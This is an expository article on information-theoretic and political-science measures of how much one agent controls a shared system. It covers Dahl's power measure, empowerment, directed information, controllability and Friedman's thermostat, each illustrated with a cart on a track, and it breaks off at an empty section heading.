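# Measuring How Much One Agent Controls the Course of a Shared System

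## What does it mean for one agent to control a shared system?

Several agents often act on the same system. Drivers share a road network, traders share a market, senators share a legislature, and computer programs may share a database. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, an organisation or a program. The system usually also changes by itself, as when a road ices over. A measure of control quantifies how much of what happens next depends on one agent. Political scientists proposed such measures in the 1950s, mostly for voters and officials. Researchers on artificial agents returned to the problem from 2005, using tools from information theory, the mathematics of communication.

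It is hard to measure how much one agent controls a shared system, for two reasons. First, the system may change on its own and end up where the agent wanted it without the agent's help. Second, other agents respond to what the agent does, so an action can have large consequences the agent never chose, or none because another agent undid it.

### States, policies and trajectories

The usual model for such situations is the Markov game, which Shapley (1953) introduced in *Stochastic Games*. Game theorists still call it a "stochastic game", while machine-learning researchers say "Markov game" (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*). A state describes the system at one moment. At each step the agents choose actions, and the next state depends on the current state, all their actions, and possibly chance. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing, which assigns a probability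 to each available action in each state. The full definition also gives every agent a reward at each step, but rewards matter little here because control concerns what an agent can do to the system, not how well the agent fares.

A trajectory is the sequence of states that the system passes through over a stated number of steps. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, for example, fix a window of T steps and treat everything inside it as one trajectory. The probability of a given run of states and actions follows from a formula that appears in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), written here for T steps:

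$$\mu(s_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Big[P(s_t\mid s_{t-1},\mathbf{a}_{t-1})\prod_{j=1}^{n}\pi^j(a^j_{t-1}\mid s_{t-1})\Big]$$

Here μ is the probability of the starting state, P is the probability of each next state given the last state and everyone's actions, and πʲ is the policy of agent j. The formula multiplies all the agents' policies together with μ and P, and doesn't split a trajectory into parts due to each agent. Defining one agent's "share" of a trajectory requires an additional rule for dividing it.

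A cart on a long straight track is about the smallest system with all of these parts. Its position is a whole number and it starts at 0. In each round the wind may shift it by one step, agent A pushes it by −1, 0 or +1, and then agent B pushes it by −1, 0 or +1. A has to choose before it can tell what the wind is doing in that round. B chooses last, having seen where the cart stands and what A did. The new position is the old one plus the wind's shift plus the two pushes: with wind +1, A +1 and B −1, the first round ends at 1. The trajectory is the list of positions at the ends of the rounds. (Strictly, a round makes two steps of a Markov game, because B moves after A, and the state must then hold A's latest push and whose turn it is as well as the position.)

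The wind, B's policy and the number of rounds can all vary. In each case, the system's own dynamics with respect to A are the way it would change if A did nothing, or followed some stated default. These dynamics include the wind and whatever B would do while A was idle.

### Three distinctions

An agent has influence when its actions affect what happens, whether or not it chose the direction of the effect. It has control when it can bring about whichever of several outcomes it chooses, or hold the system at one. On a calm day with B idle, A has both, since it can put the cart at −1, 0 or 1 as it likes.

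Now suppose the wind shifts the cart by −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability. If A pushes +1, the cart ends the round at 0, 1 or 2, each with probability one third. If A does not push, it ends at −1, 0 or 1, again with equal probability. A's push influences where the cart ends up, but A has very little control, because it cannot get the cart to any chosen position more than a third of the time, and the cart ends at 0 a third of the time whatever A does.

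A has some control under a looser standard. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (Riker, 1964) reports that the political scientist James March tied influence to the ability to restrict outcomes. On this view, an agent controls the future to the degree that it can narrow the range of what may happen. In the wind, the round could end anywhere from −2 to 2, and each of A's pushes cuts those five positions to three. So A can rule out some positions, although it can't guarantee any particular one.

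The control an agent could exercise also differs from the control it does exercise. On the calm day, A may never push, so the cart stays at 0, even though A could send it elsewhere at any time. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) state explicitly in *Empowerment* that empowerment concerns what an agent could change, whether or not it does. Riker's older terms for the same contrast are "power" for the ability to exercise influence and "cause" for the actual exercise of it.

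An agent can have control without exercising it, but it can't exercise control it doesn't have. Someone watching only the cart can easily misjudge whether an agent is exercising control. Suppose B pushes −1 and A pushes +1 in every round. The cart ends every round at 0, just as it does when both agents are asleep, but now A is holding it there.

The remaining distinction is between the control an agent has given what the others do and the control it has whatever they do. On the calm day, if B never pushes, A chooses among three end positions. If B always pushes +1, A still chooses among three, which are now 0, 1 and 2. If B undoes every push that A makes, the cart ends every round at 0 and A has no control over where it ends. Garrido-Merchán states the general fact that once the policies of all the other agents are fixed, they become part of the transition probabilities, and the remaining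 agent faces an ordinary one-agent problem. This equivalence fails when the other agents are learning, because their policies then change from one episode to the next.

Controlling the cart whatever B does is a much harder standard. A can choose any of three positions when B is idle, but cannot guarantee any one of them when B can act, because B sees the push and can counter it. The most A can guarantee by pushing +1 is that the cart will not end up to the left of 0.

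The order of moves strongly affects how much A controls. If B had to push first and A could see the push, A could cancel it and hold the cart at 0 whatever B did. Payoffs show the same gap between what a player gets against one particular opponent and the most it can guarantee against every opponent. In one of Garrido-Merchán's worked examples, these are 6.71 and 4.74.

### Bits and interventions

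Counting the positions that A can reach works on a calm day and stops working when chance comes in. Information theory has a way of counting that copes with chance. The entropy of a random quantity is the uncertainty about it, measured in bits:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where the pᵢ are the probabilities of its possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten comes to about 0.47 bits. The bit itself goes back to Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* of 1948, in which a device with two stable positions, such as a relay, stores one bit.

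Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing one variable provides about another. It equals the entropy of one variable minus the entropy that remains once the other is known. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and calls out the result. If the friend is always right, the call removes the whole bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information between call and coin is one bit. If the friend gets one toss in ten wrong at random, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the friend calls without looking, it is zero. If the friend always calls the opposite of what the coin shows, it is one bit again, because anybody who knows the habit can work out the toss. Mutual information measures how closely two variables are related, whether or not the relationship is the one somebody wanted, so it is nearer to influence than to control.

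Statistical dependence is also symmetric. Knowing the call gives as much information about the coin as knowing the coin gives about the call, even though shouting "heads" doesn't turn the coin over. Finding out which of two variables depends on the other requires an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take.

Two everyday cases in Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) show why obedience alone doesn't establish control. A man on a street corner commands all drivers to keep to the right side of the road, and they all do. A policeman at an intersection where most traffic goes straight ahead orders it to turn, and it turns. If a coin toss decided what each man ordered, the traffic at the intersection would turn left or right with the coin, but the drivers on the other street would keep right even when told to keep left.

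Riker connects this way of thinking with the philosopher Douglas Gasking, who compared causes to recipes: heat causes iron to glow in the sense that you make iron glow by heating it. Riker objects that a recipe treats every other relevant variable as fixed. For example, a monopolist who restricts supply raises the price, provided demand stays the same. In the cart example, the effect of setting A's push to +1 likewise depends on the wind and on how B responds.

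### Dahl's difference between two probabilities

Dahl's own starting point was an intuition: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He turned it into a subtraction. Let w be some act of A's and x some response of B's. The amount of A's power, which Dahl labelled M for the German *Macht*, is

$$M=P(B\text{ does }x\mid A\text{ does }w)-P(B\text{ does }x\mid A\text{ does not do }w)$$

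Suppose the Senate will raise taxes with probability 0.4 if the President makes a television appeal for a tax increase, and 0.1 if he does not. Then M is 0.3. In Dahl's example of a student, Jones has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request does not change that chance, so M is zero. A threat to fail him in the course raises it to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. The largest possible value, 1, means that B always does x if A acts and never does x if A does not.

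Dahl confined power to relations among people, but the subtraction works just as well on the cart. On the windy day with B idle, comparing a push of +1 with no push gives an M of one third for the outcome "the cart ends at 2", minus one third for "ends at −1", and zero for "ends at 1", which happens a third of the time either way. The same push therefore has positive, negative or zero power depending on which outcome the investigator chooses, and the formula has no rule for combining these values.

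Dahl's M measures potential rather than exercised control. It describes what would follow if A acted, and it stays the same if A never does. But M applies to only one named act at a time, and its value for Jones is 0 or 0.98 depending on the act.

Dahl's formula does not separate influence from control. He uses the two words interchangeably, along with "power", and his measure M does not depend on what A intends. He even allows power to be negative, as when a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn and the request makes the boy go swimming instead. Riker replies that this is still a usable kind of influence, since a father who foresees the reaction can ask for the opposite of what he wants. In that case, the father's knowledge of his son turns the influence into control, but the formula has no term for knowledge.

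M also doesn't show whether A would keep its power if everyone else behaved differently, because both probabilities depend on how the others actually behave. Dahl, March and D. Nasatir partly addressed this problem in a study of the US Senate. They compared senators in pairs and computed each one's effect on the chance that a bill would pass, once with the other senator in favour and once with the other opposed. They ranked one senator above the other only if his effect was larger in both cases.

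The same study exposed another kind of weakness. Its data were recorded votes, so a senator who merely guesses how the majority will vote and votes the same way will rank first. Dahl called this senator the chameleon. The formula uses ordinary conditional probabilities, and Dahl deliberately avoided the word "cause". Without an intervention, or a substitute for one, M attributes the Senate's decisions to the chameleon.

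Riker compared Dahl's definition with four others from the same years and found at least four distinct meanings among the five. In one of his examples, three participants have equal chances to influence an outcome and no chance to influence each other. An index by Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik, based on how often a voter casts the deciding vote, gives each participant a power of one third. Dahl's measure gives zero for every pair. Both figures are correct, because the index measures power over outcomes and Dahl's measures power over people. An agent in a shared system may have either kind of power without the other. Riker thought there was probably no hope of finding a more general definition that would reconcile all five. The newer measures differ from one another in much the same way, and the differences are fairly easy to describe using the cart.

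| Measure | The question it answers about the cart |
|---|---|
| Empowerment | How many bits could A's pushes carry, at most, to the later positions that A can sense? |
| Effective empowerment | How many bits do A's pushes carry under the policy that A in fact follows? |
| Directed information | How many bits flow forward in time from pushes to positions, when A also reacts to the positions? |
| Interventional and counterfactual effects | How would the trajectory differ from a stated baseline, such as A not pushing at all? |
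| Agent-specific effect | How much of the effect of A's push passes through B's later pushes? |
| Capability | How likely is A to get the cart to a given position, if it tries? |
| Goal revelation | How much does the trajectory tell about which position A was aiming for? |
| Bystander disempowerment | If B assists A, how much effective empowerment does a third agent lose, compared with B following a reference policy? |

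## How much of the future can an agent's actions determine?

Most of the newer measures build on empowerment. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, treated an agent's surroundings as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by acting and receives it, perhaps garbled, through its own sensor. The input is a sequence of n actions and the output is the sensor's reading after the last of them. Everything in between belongs to the channel, including whatever the system does by itself. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest mutual information between input and output that any way of choosing the actions can achieve:

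$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n\mid s)$$

Here s is the present state, A₁ to Aₙ are the actions, Sₙ is the sensor's reading after n steps, and p gives the probability that the agent picks each sequence of actions. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a general-purpose drive for animals and robots that have no specific task, and they summed up their advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

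The formula takes a maximum because mutual information depends on the agent's habits. If A always pushes the cart by +1, its pushes carry no information, since anyone who knows the habit could predict them. Taking the maximum removes this dependence, so the result describes the agent's situation. Klyubin and colleagues give a second reason, which is that capacity, unlike mutual information, has a direction, from actions to sensor, because it assumes the agent intervenes by setting its actions freely.

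Choosing all sequences equally often does not always give the maximum. In three calm rounds with B idle, A has 27 sequences of pushes, and the cart can end at any of seven positions, from −3 to 3. Seven sequences end at 0 but only one ends at 3, so the end position carries 2.53 bits if A chooses among all 27 equally often. If A instead uses only seven sequences, one for each end position, and chooses them equally often, the end position carries log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits.

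### Counting reachable futures

When nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor readings the agent can bring about. Salge and colleagues derive this in two steps. First, the actions determine the reading, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the reading. Second, that entropy is largest when all reachable readings are equally likely. For the cart with B idle, the readings are easy to count by hand. The right-hand column adds a steady wind that shifts the cart by +2 in every round.

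| What A's sensor reads | Calm day | Steady wind of +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Position after one round | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Position after three rounds | log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits | 2.81 bits |
| Positions after each of three rounds | log₂ 27 = 4.75 bits | 4.75 bits |
| Only whether the cart is right of the start, after one round | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In the steady wind, A can no longer stop the cart from moving right, because it can push by one step at most. After three rounds the cart stands somewhere between 3 and 9. But A still chooses among three, seven or 27 futures, and the first three figures do not change. Empowerment depends on how many futures an agent can choose among, not on where those futures lie. Any part of the system's own dynamics that is perfectly predictable and shifts every future alike therefore has no effect on it.

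The last row shows how much the figure depends on the sensor. On a calm day, A can choose whether the crude sensor reads "right of the start" or "not right of the start", so the figure is one bit. In the wind, the cart ends to the right whatever A does, so the figure is zero, even though A's pushes move the cart exactly as much as on a calm day.

A sensor can also record too much. If A's sensor kept a log of A's own pushes, A's empowerment over three rounds would be 4.75 bits even with the cart's brakes locked. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent that can sense every action it has taken has the same empowerment in every state.

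Klyubin and colleagues found the same dependence in a simulation. Their agent lives on an endless grid and at each step moves to one of the four neighbouring cells or stays put. It can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. They then added a box that the agent can push, and let the sensor read the box's position too. Near the box, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because routes that end in the same cell may leave the box in different places. When the sensor read only the agent's own position, empowerment was again 5.93 bits everywhere, although the agent could still push the box. A box too heavy to push lowered empowerment slightly, to as little as 5.86 bits, because it blocked some of the agent's paths.

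The horizon, meaning the number of steps n, matters just as much. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent makes two choices, each 0 or 1. A display shows 0 until the end, when it shows 1 if the choices differed and 0 if they matched. The first choice makes no visible difference after one step, so empowerment at the start is zero over one step but one bit over two. The final display shows only whether the choices differed, so it doesn't reveal what either choice was.

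In the other experiment by Klyubin and colleagues, the agent walks through a maze of ten by ten cells and senses its own position. One-step empowerment ranges from 1 to 2.32 bits and depends only on the walls beside the agent. At five steps it ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells). At ten steps it ranges from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and the cells with high empowerment are roughly those with a short average distance to the rest of the maze. But a longer horizon doesn't always give a more useful map. Salge and colleagues note that over 100 steps the agent could get from any cell to any other, so every cell would score log₂ 100, about 6.64 bits. They use the name "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" for this problem, in which an agent that can do everything has no reason to prefer one place to another.

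An empowerment figure means little without its sensor and horizon. An investigator comparing two agents in one system must use the same sensor and horizon for both, or explain why these should differ.

### Chance and the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

When the wind blows at random, counting no longer works, and the investigator has to find the best probabilities for the actions numerically. The standard method is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. It needs the probability p(s|a) of each reading s after each action a (or each action sequence, which counts as one long action), and it goes as follows:

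1. Give every action a starting probability, for example an equal one. None may be zero, because the algorithm only multiplies and could never bring that action back.
2. Work out how often each reading would occur under these probabilities.
3. For each action, compute how far its own readings stand out from that overall mixture, on average and in bits. Call this number d.
4. Multiply the probability of each action by 2 to the power d, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
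5. Average d over the actions to estimate the capacity, and repeat from step 2 until the estimate changes by less than some chosen amount.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$d_a=\sum_s p(s\mid a)\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{\sum_b p(b)\,p(s\mid b)},\qquad p_{\text{new}}(a)=\frac{p(a)\,2^{d_a}}{\sum_b p(b)\,2^{d_b}}$$

In one round of the cart example, the wind shifts the cart by −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability. The algorithm starts by giving each of A's three pushes a probability of one third, so the cart ends at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. Pushing left or right has a d of 0.72 bits, because it sometimes takes the cart to an outer position that no other push can reach. Not pushing has a d of 0.39 bits. The average is 0.612 bits. After step 4, the probability of not pushing falls from 33 to 28 per cent, and the estimate rises to 0.627 bits. Another pass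 raises it to 0.637 bits.

The estimate rises slowly towards two thirds of a bit, and the probability of not pushing shrinks towards zero. If A only pushes −1 or +1, each half the time, the end position reveals the push unless the cart ends at 0, which happens a third of the time. The end position therefore gives one bit of information about the push in two rounds out of three, an average of two thirds of a bit per round.

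A steady wind of +2 leaves A's empowerment at 1.58 bits, while a random wind half as strong cuts it to 0.67. With the choice of pushes that achieves 0.67 bits, the end position has an entropy of 2.25 bits, and the random wind accounts for the other 1.58. One could say that A controls 30 per cent of the outcome, in the sense that its pushes account for 30 per cent of the uncertainty about where the cart ends up. This differs from A's share of the movement. In the steady wind, A's pushes account for all of the uncertainty, even though the wind moves the cart at least twice as far as A does.

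A cannot guarantee any position in the random wind, even though its channel capacity is 0.67 bits. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note, channel capacity describes how much a sender can communicate by coding a message over many repeated uses of the channel. If A played a thousand windy rounds, it could use its pushes to transmit nearly 667 bits, almost without error, to someone watching the cart. This would not give A any more control over where the cart stands after the next round. The number of bits translates directly into a number of futures A can choose from only in a system without chance.

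The figure also depends on what the agent knows. Suppose a coin toss decides whether A's lever is reversed, and the day is calm. If A knows how the lever is wired, it has its full 1.58 bits. If it does not know, pushes of −1 and +1 have the same effect on average, so only whether A pushes makes a difference, which gives it one bit. Salge and colleagues, following Capdepuy (2010), state the general rule that empowerment computed without knowledge of the state never exceeds the average empowerment of an agent that knows it.

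Calculating empowerment over long horizons takes a lot of computation because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the maze, where the agent has five actions, there are close to ten million sequences of ten steps. One shortcut, which Salge and colleagues credit to Anthony and co-workers, is to compute empowerment over a few steps, keep only the sequences that contribute most, and extend those.

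### Plans that react

All these figures assume that A fixes its pushes in advance, which engineers call open-loop control. A person steering a real cart would watch it and correct for the wind. This is closed-loop control, and it can make a large difference. In a two-round example, the wind is randomly −1, 0 or +1 in the first round and absent in the second, and the sensor reads only the final position. With pushes fixed in advance, the cart can end at seven positions, so the final position has an entropy of at most 2.81 bits. The wind accounts for 1.58 of these whichever pushes A chooses, which leaves at most 1.22 bits for A.

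Now suppose A can see the cart between the rounds. A picks a target of −1, 0 or 1 and pushes the cart by that amount in the first round. It then sees how far the wind has shifted the cart and pushes it back by the same distance in the second. The cart ends on target every time, so A's choice of plan carries at least 1.58 bits.

But if the sensor records the position after both rounds, feedback adds nothing here. With or without it, the windy round contributes at most 0.67 bits and the calm round at most 1.58. This may help explain why researchers have differed on how much feedback matters. In 2013 Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios, but noted that Capdepuy had already found an example in which it raised empowerment.

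Feedback also makes ordinary mutual information overstate A's control. When A reacts to the cart, its pushes contain information about where the cart has been, and mutual information counts this as well as the pushes' effect on the cart. Suppose A's lever is disconnected and the wind blows at random in two rounds. A does not push in the first round, and in the second it pushes whichever way the cart has just moved. The pushes completely reveal the first round's wind, so they share 1.58 bits with the cart's path, although they have not moved the cart.

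Directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990, fixes this. At each step it counts only what the actions up to that point add to a prediction of the next state, given all the earlier states:

$$I(\mathbf{A}\to\xi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_1,\dots,A_t;\,S_t\mid S_0,\dots,S_{t-1})$$

This is zero for the disconnected lever because the earlier position is already known by the second round, and A's push adds nothing to it.

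Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define closed-loop empowerment as the maximum directed information from actions to the whole trajectory, over all policies that can react to what has happened so far. It is never lower than open-loop empowerment, since a policy need not react. It cannot exceed the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of actions. For three rounds of the cart, this ceiling is 3 log₂ 3, or 4.75 bits, and the cart reaches it exactly on a calm day. The ceiling is low for an agent with few choices, even if those choices have large effects. Someone who can open a dam or leave it shut has one bit of empowerment over that decision, regardless of how much land the water would flood.

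Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, develop a variant of empowerment that takes feedback into account and use it to drive simulated agents. They report that it copes better with noise in delicate situations and that, through what they call "empowerment cushioning", it carries solutions for deterministic problems over to noisy and occasionally adversarial versions of the same problems. These results support using the variant to motivate robots, but they are less direct evidence on whether it is the right measure for an agent whose behaviour is driven by something else.

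### What the agent actually does with its options

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) distinguish "potential empowerment", the maximum mutual information, from "effective empowerment", the mutual information under the policy the agent actually follows. They credit the distinction to Capdepuy. In their formal version, the input is a skill instead of a sequence of raw actions, and the output is the state at a random later moment. A skill is one of a set of behaviors, each of which may respond to the state.

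Researchers illustrated the difference between potential and effective empowerment with a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. When they trained it to seek states with high potential empowerment, it climbed to the top, where the most routes are open. When they trained it for high effective empowerment, it ran down a different side of the hill for each skill.

On the cart, A's effective empowerment is zero if A always pushes right, even though A moves the cart from 0 to 3 over three calm rounds. If A picks each push at random, its effective empowerment over the whole path is 4.75 bits, the largest possible value, although A is not trying to get the cart anywhere. Effective empowerment measures how much variation in an agent's actions shows up in the world, so it is zero for an agent that has one fixed purpose and a single way of pursuing it. Detecting that agent's effect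 requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

### Systems that vary continuously

Real carts can move by any distance, not just whole steps. If A could push by any real number and its sensor read the position exactly, A could encode unlimited information in the decimals of a single push, and its empowerment would be infinite. Empowerment is finite only if the system has some noise and the pushes are limited. The usual limit is on power, meaning the average of the squared pushes, added up over the whole period.

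Even then, no general formula exists. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, get around this by assuming that the agent is weak. They first let the system run with no action at all, which gives the uncontrolled path. They then work out how much a very small push at one moment would shift the state at each later moment, by multiplying together the rates at which small displacements grow or shrink along the path. They collect these sensitivities in a matrix F, so that

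$$\Delta x = F\,\Delta a+\text{noise}$$

where Δa lists the pushes and Δx lists the resulting departures from the uncontrolled path. The path itself does not appear in the equation, just as the steady wind dropped out of the count on the cart. The system's own dynamics still matter, because they determine F.

The remaining problem is one that communication engineers solved long ago. A standard operation on matrices, the singular value decomposition, splits the system into separate channels. Each channel is a pattern of pushes that moves the state in one direction of its own, with a gain σᵢ, the singular value. If N is the variance of the noise and Pᵢ the power that the agent puts into channel i, the capacity is

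$$C=\max_{\sum_i P_i\le P}\ \sum_i \tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_i^2P_i}{N}\Big)$$

(Salge and colleagues and Tiomkin and colleagues print the gains without the squares. The standard result for a linear channel has them.)

The best way to divide the power is called water-filling. The agent first puts power into the channel with the highest gain. Each further unit adds less capacity than the one before, and once it adds no more than the first unit would in the next-best channel, the agent puts power into that channel too. Suppose the squared gains are 4 and 1 and the noise variance is 1. If the total power is below 0.75, all of it goes into the first channel. If the total is 2.75, the first channel gets 1.75 and carries 1.5 bits, the second gets 1 and carries 0.5 bits, and the capacity is 2 bits.

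The simplest continuous cart has the rule x′ = x + u, where x is the position, u is the push and x′ is the next position. Over three steps the final position is the starting position plus the sum of the three pushes. Let the total power be 1, and let the only noise be an error of variance 1 in the final reading. The matrix F is the single row (1, 1, 1), and its squared gain is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so empowerment is

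$$\tfrac12\log_2(1+3)=1\text{ bit}$$

To get this bit, A must make all three pushes identical, so that they add up. If it uses the same power on a single push, or on three pushes that it chooses independently, it gets only half a bit.

### Controllability in bits

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines, has its own test of whether an agent can control a system. Around 1960 Rudolf Kalman called a system controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. For a linear system x′ = Mx + Bu over T steps, the relevant matrix is the same F, with the blocks B, MB, M²B and so on up to Mᵀ⁻¹B, where the exponent is T−1. The system is controllable in T steps if F reaches every dimension of the state. Engineers often work with the matrix that results from multiplying F by its own transpose, which they call the controllability Gramian:

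$$W=FF^{\mathsf T}=\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}M^kBB^{\mathsf T}(M^{\mathsf T})^k$$

The eigenvalues of W, the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions, are the squared gains σᵢ² in the capacity formula. For the cart above, W is the number 3. Kalman's test checks only whether any eigenvalue is zero, while empowerment depends on the size of all of them. If the rule becomes x′ = x + 0.001u, as if A were pushing a freight train, the system is still controllable in Kalman's sense, because his definition sets no limit on the pushes. But with a power of 1, A's empowerment falls to about two millionths of a bit.

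Controllability and empowerment can also give different results within one system. Suppose the cart has momentum, so that A's push changes the speed and the speed then changes the position. After two steps A can reach any combination of position and speed, so the system passes Kalman's test in both dimensions. The eigenvalues of W are 2.62 and 0.38. With noise of variance 1 in each reading, water-filling puts all the power into the channel with the larger eigenvalue unless the total exceeds about 2.24. An agent with a power of 1 therefore does best to use only one combination of position and speed, which gives it 0.93 bits. Salge and colleagues draw a similar general contrast, in which controllability is a whole number of dimensions and empowerment can take any value from zero upwards.

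The system's dynamics can also help the agent. If the rule for the cart becomes x′ = 2x + u, displacements double at each step, so early pushes grow. The squared gain over three steps is then 16 + 4 + 1 = 21, and empowerment rises from 1 bit to 2.23 bits. With x′ = ½x + u, displacements shrink by half at each step, and empowerment falls to 0.60 bits. These differences depend on where the noise enters. If a random shock of variance 1 accompanies every push and the final reading is exact, the dynamics amplify the shocks as much as the pushes, and empowerment is half a bit under all three rules. Tiomkin and colleagues make the same point when they insist on including noise in the observation.

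Their main experiment relies on this amplification. A motor can turn a hanging pendulum with a torque of at most 1 newton metre, too little to lift it upright in one go. The agent has no goal. At each moment it computes its empowerment half a second ahead and takes whichever action leads to the highest value. The agent swung the pendulum back and forth, got it upright after about 13 seconds, and held it there with very small torques. The pendulum is unstable when upright, so a small push now makes a large difference later. The same method balanced a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint.

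The agent prefers the upright position only when the motor is weak. At low power only the largest gain matters, while at high power all the gains do. With a power of 0.5, a state with one channel of squared gain 4 yields 0.79 bits, compared with 0.58 for a state with two channels of squared gain 2. With a power of 10, the first state yields 2.68 bits and the second 3.46. Salge and colleagues saw such a reversal in their pendulum, which the agent left hanging at the bottom when the motor was strong enough.

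## Why does watching an agent not reveal how much it controls?

An investigator who knows how a system works can compute an agent's empowerment. Often, though, the investigator only has a record of what the agent did and what happened next, such as a central bank's interest rates and the inflation that followed. That record may show no sign of an agent's full control, or may make an agent with no effect appear to control everything.

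### Control that leaves no trace

Suppose the wind shifts the cart by −1, 0 or +1 at random, and this time A can see the wind before it pushes. A pushes the opposite way by the same amount, so the cart never moves. Because its position never varies, it has zero entropy and shares no information with anything. A's effective empowerment and the directed information from its pushes to the positions are therefore both zero. But if A stops pushing, the wind moves the cart, and its position after one round has an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

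Economists call this problem Milton Friedman's thermostat, after a 2003 article in which he compared the US central bank to a thermostat. In a house with a good thermostat, the furnace burns more fuel on cold days to keep the rooms at one temperature. Fuel use correlates closely with the weather outside and not at all with the temperature indoors. A visitor who relied on these correlations might conclude that the furnace doesn't heat the rooms. Similarly, if a central bank held inflation perfectly steady, its policy would show no correlation with inflation.

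Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller to see how strong the effect is. The controller keeps a variable P close to a target R, while a disturbance D pushes P around. Its output O changes in proportion to the error:

$$\frac{dO}{dt}=k(R-P),\qquad P=O+D$$

With the target fixed, the controller's output had a correlation of −0.999 with the disturbance and 0.002 with P, the variable being controlled. The disturbance and P had a correlation of 0.043, which Kennaway counts as indistinguishable from zero. So the only strong correlation was between the output and the disturbance, which have no direct connection because the controller senses P but not the disturbance. Many methods of inferring causes from records assume that causally connected variables are correlated unless their effects happen to cancel out. A controller makes them cancel by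 design, and a longer record does not help.

Disturbing the system is more informative than watching it. If a force that should move the cart doesn't, something is probably cancelling that force, and an investigator can look for whatever varies to oppose it. (Locked brakes would also hold the cart, but nobody would be pushing back.) In Kennaway's example, a candle placed next to a room thermostat doesn't make the thermostat warmer, but it makes the rest of the room cooler because the furnace burns less. Someone who had found the furnace but not the thermostat might wrongly assume that the furnace detects candles and look for the sensor.

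### What it takes to hold a system steady

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) how many different responses a regulator needs. His "law of requisite variety" applies when, for any given response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. In bits, it is

$$H(\text{outcome})\ \ge\ H(\text{disturbance})-H(\text{response})$$

A needs three different pushes to cancel three winds. With only two, its response would have an entropy of at most one bit, so at least 0.58 bits of uncertainty about the cart's position would remain. The actual amount would be 0.92 bits, because A could bring the cart to the same position under only two of the three winds.

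A regulator also needs information. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a bound on the entropy that a controller can remove from a system:

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}}\ \le\ \Delta H_{\text{open}}+I(X;C)$$

The left-hand side is the entropy removed with feedback. ΔH_open is the most a controller can remove without looking at the system, and I(X;C) is the information it gathers about the state X. For the cart, let X be the position to which the wind alone would take it. A push that A chooses blindly only shifts the possible positions and removes no entropy, so all of the 1.58 bits that the perfect regulator removes must come from what it sees. If A could see only whether the wind was blowing to the right, it would gather 0.92 bits per round. Its best plan would be to cancel that wind and otherwise do nothing, which removes 0.67 bits.

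A brake that dragged the cart back to 0 from wherever the wind had put it would need no information, but A needs information to control an unstable system. If the distance from the target doubles at each step, as in the rule x′ = 2x + u, uncertainty grows by one bit per step, and A must gather at least one bit per step to stop that growth. Touchette and Lloyd apply this reasoning to a chaotic system, in which small differences keep growing.

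The bound lets an investigator learn something from a cart that never moves. If the wind is known to vary by 1.58 bits per round, and no blind push or brake could have kept the cart still, then somebody must be gathering at least 1.58 bits per round. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd add that control is perfect exactly when the resulting state is statistically independent of every source of noise. Under perfect control, the cart's final position should therefore give no information about the wind.

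Holding a system steady and varying it at will are both forms of control, but they need different measures. One way to measure steadying is to subtract the position's entropy when A acts from its entropy when A is idle, though idleness is only one possible comparison. The perfect regulator scores 1.58 bits. If A instead pushes at random on a calm day, it scores −1.58 bits, because it creates all the uncertainty in the position. The mutual information between push and position is zero for the regulator and 1.58 bits for the random pusher.

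Many agents do both at once. In the two-round example with feedback, A picked a target of −1, 0 or 1 and used the second round to correct for the wind. If A picks the target at random, the cart's final position has an entropy of 1.58 bits with or without A, so the subtraction gives zero. An investigator who knows A's target also knows where the cart will end up, so repeating the subtraction with that knowledge gives the full 1.58 bits.

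### Patterns without any effect

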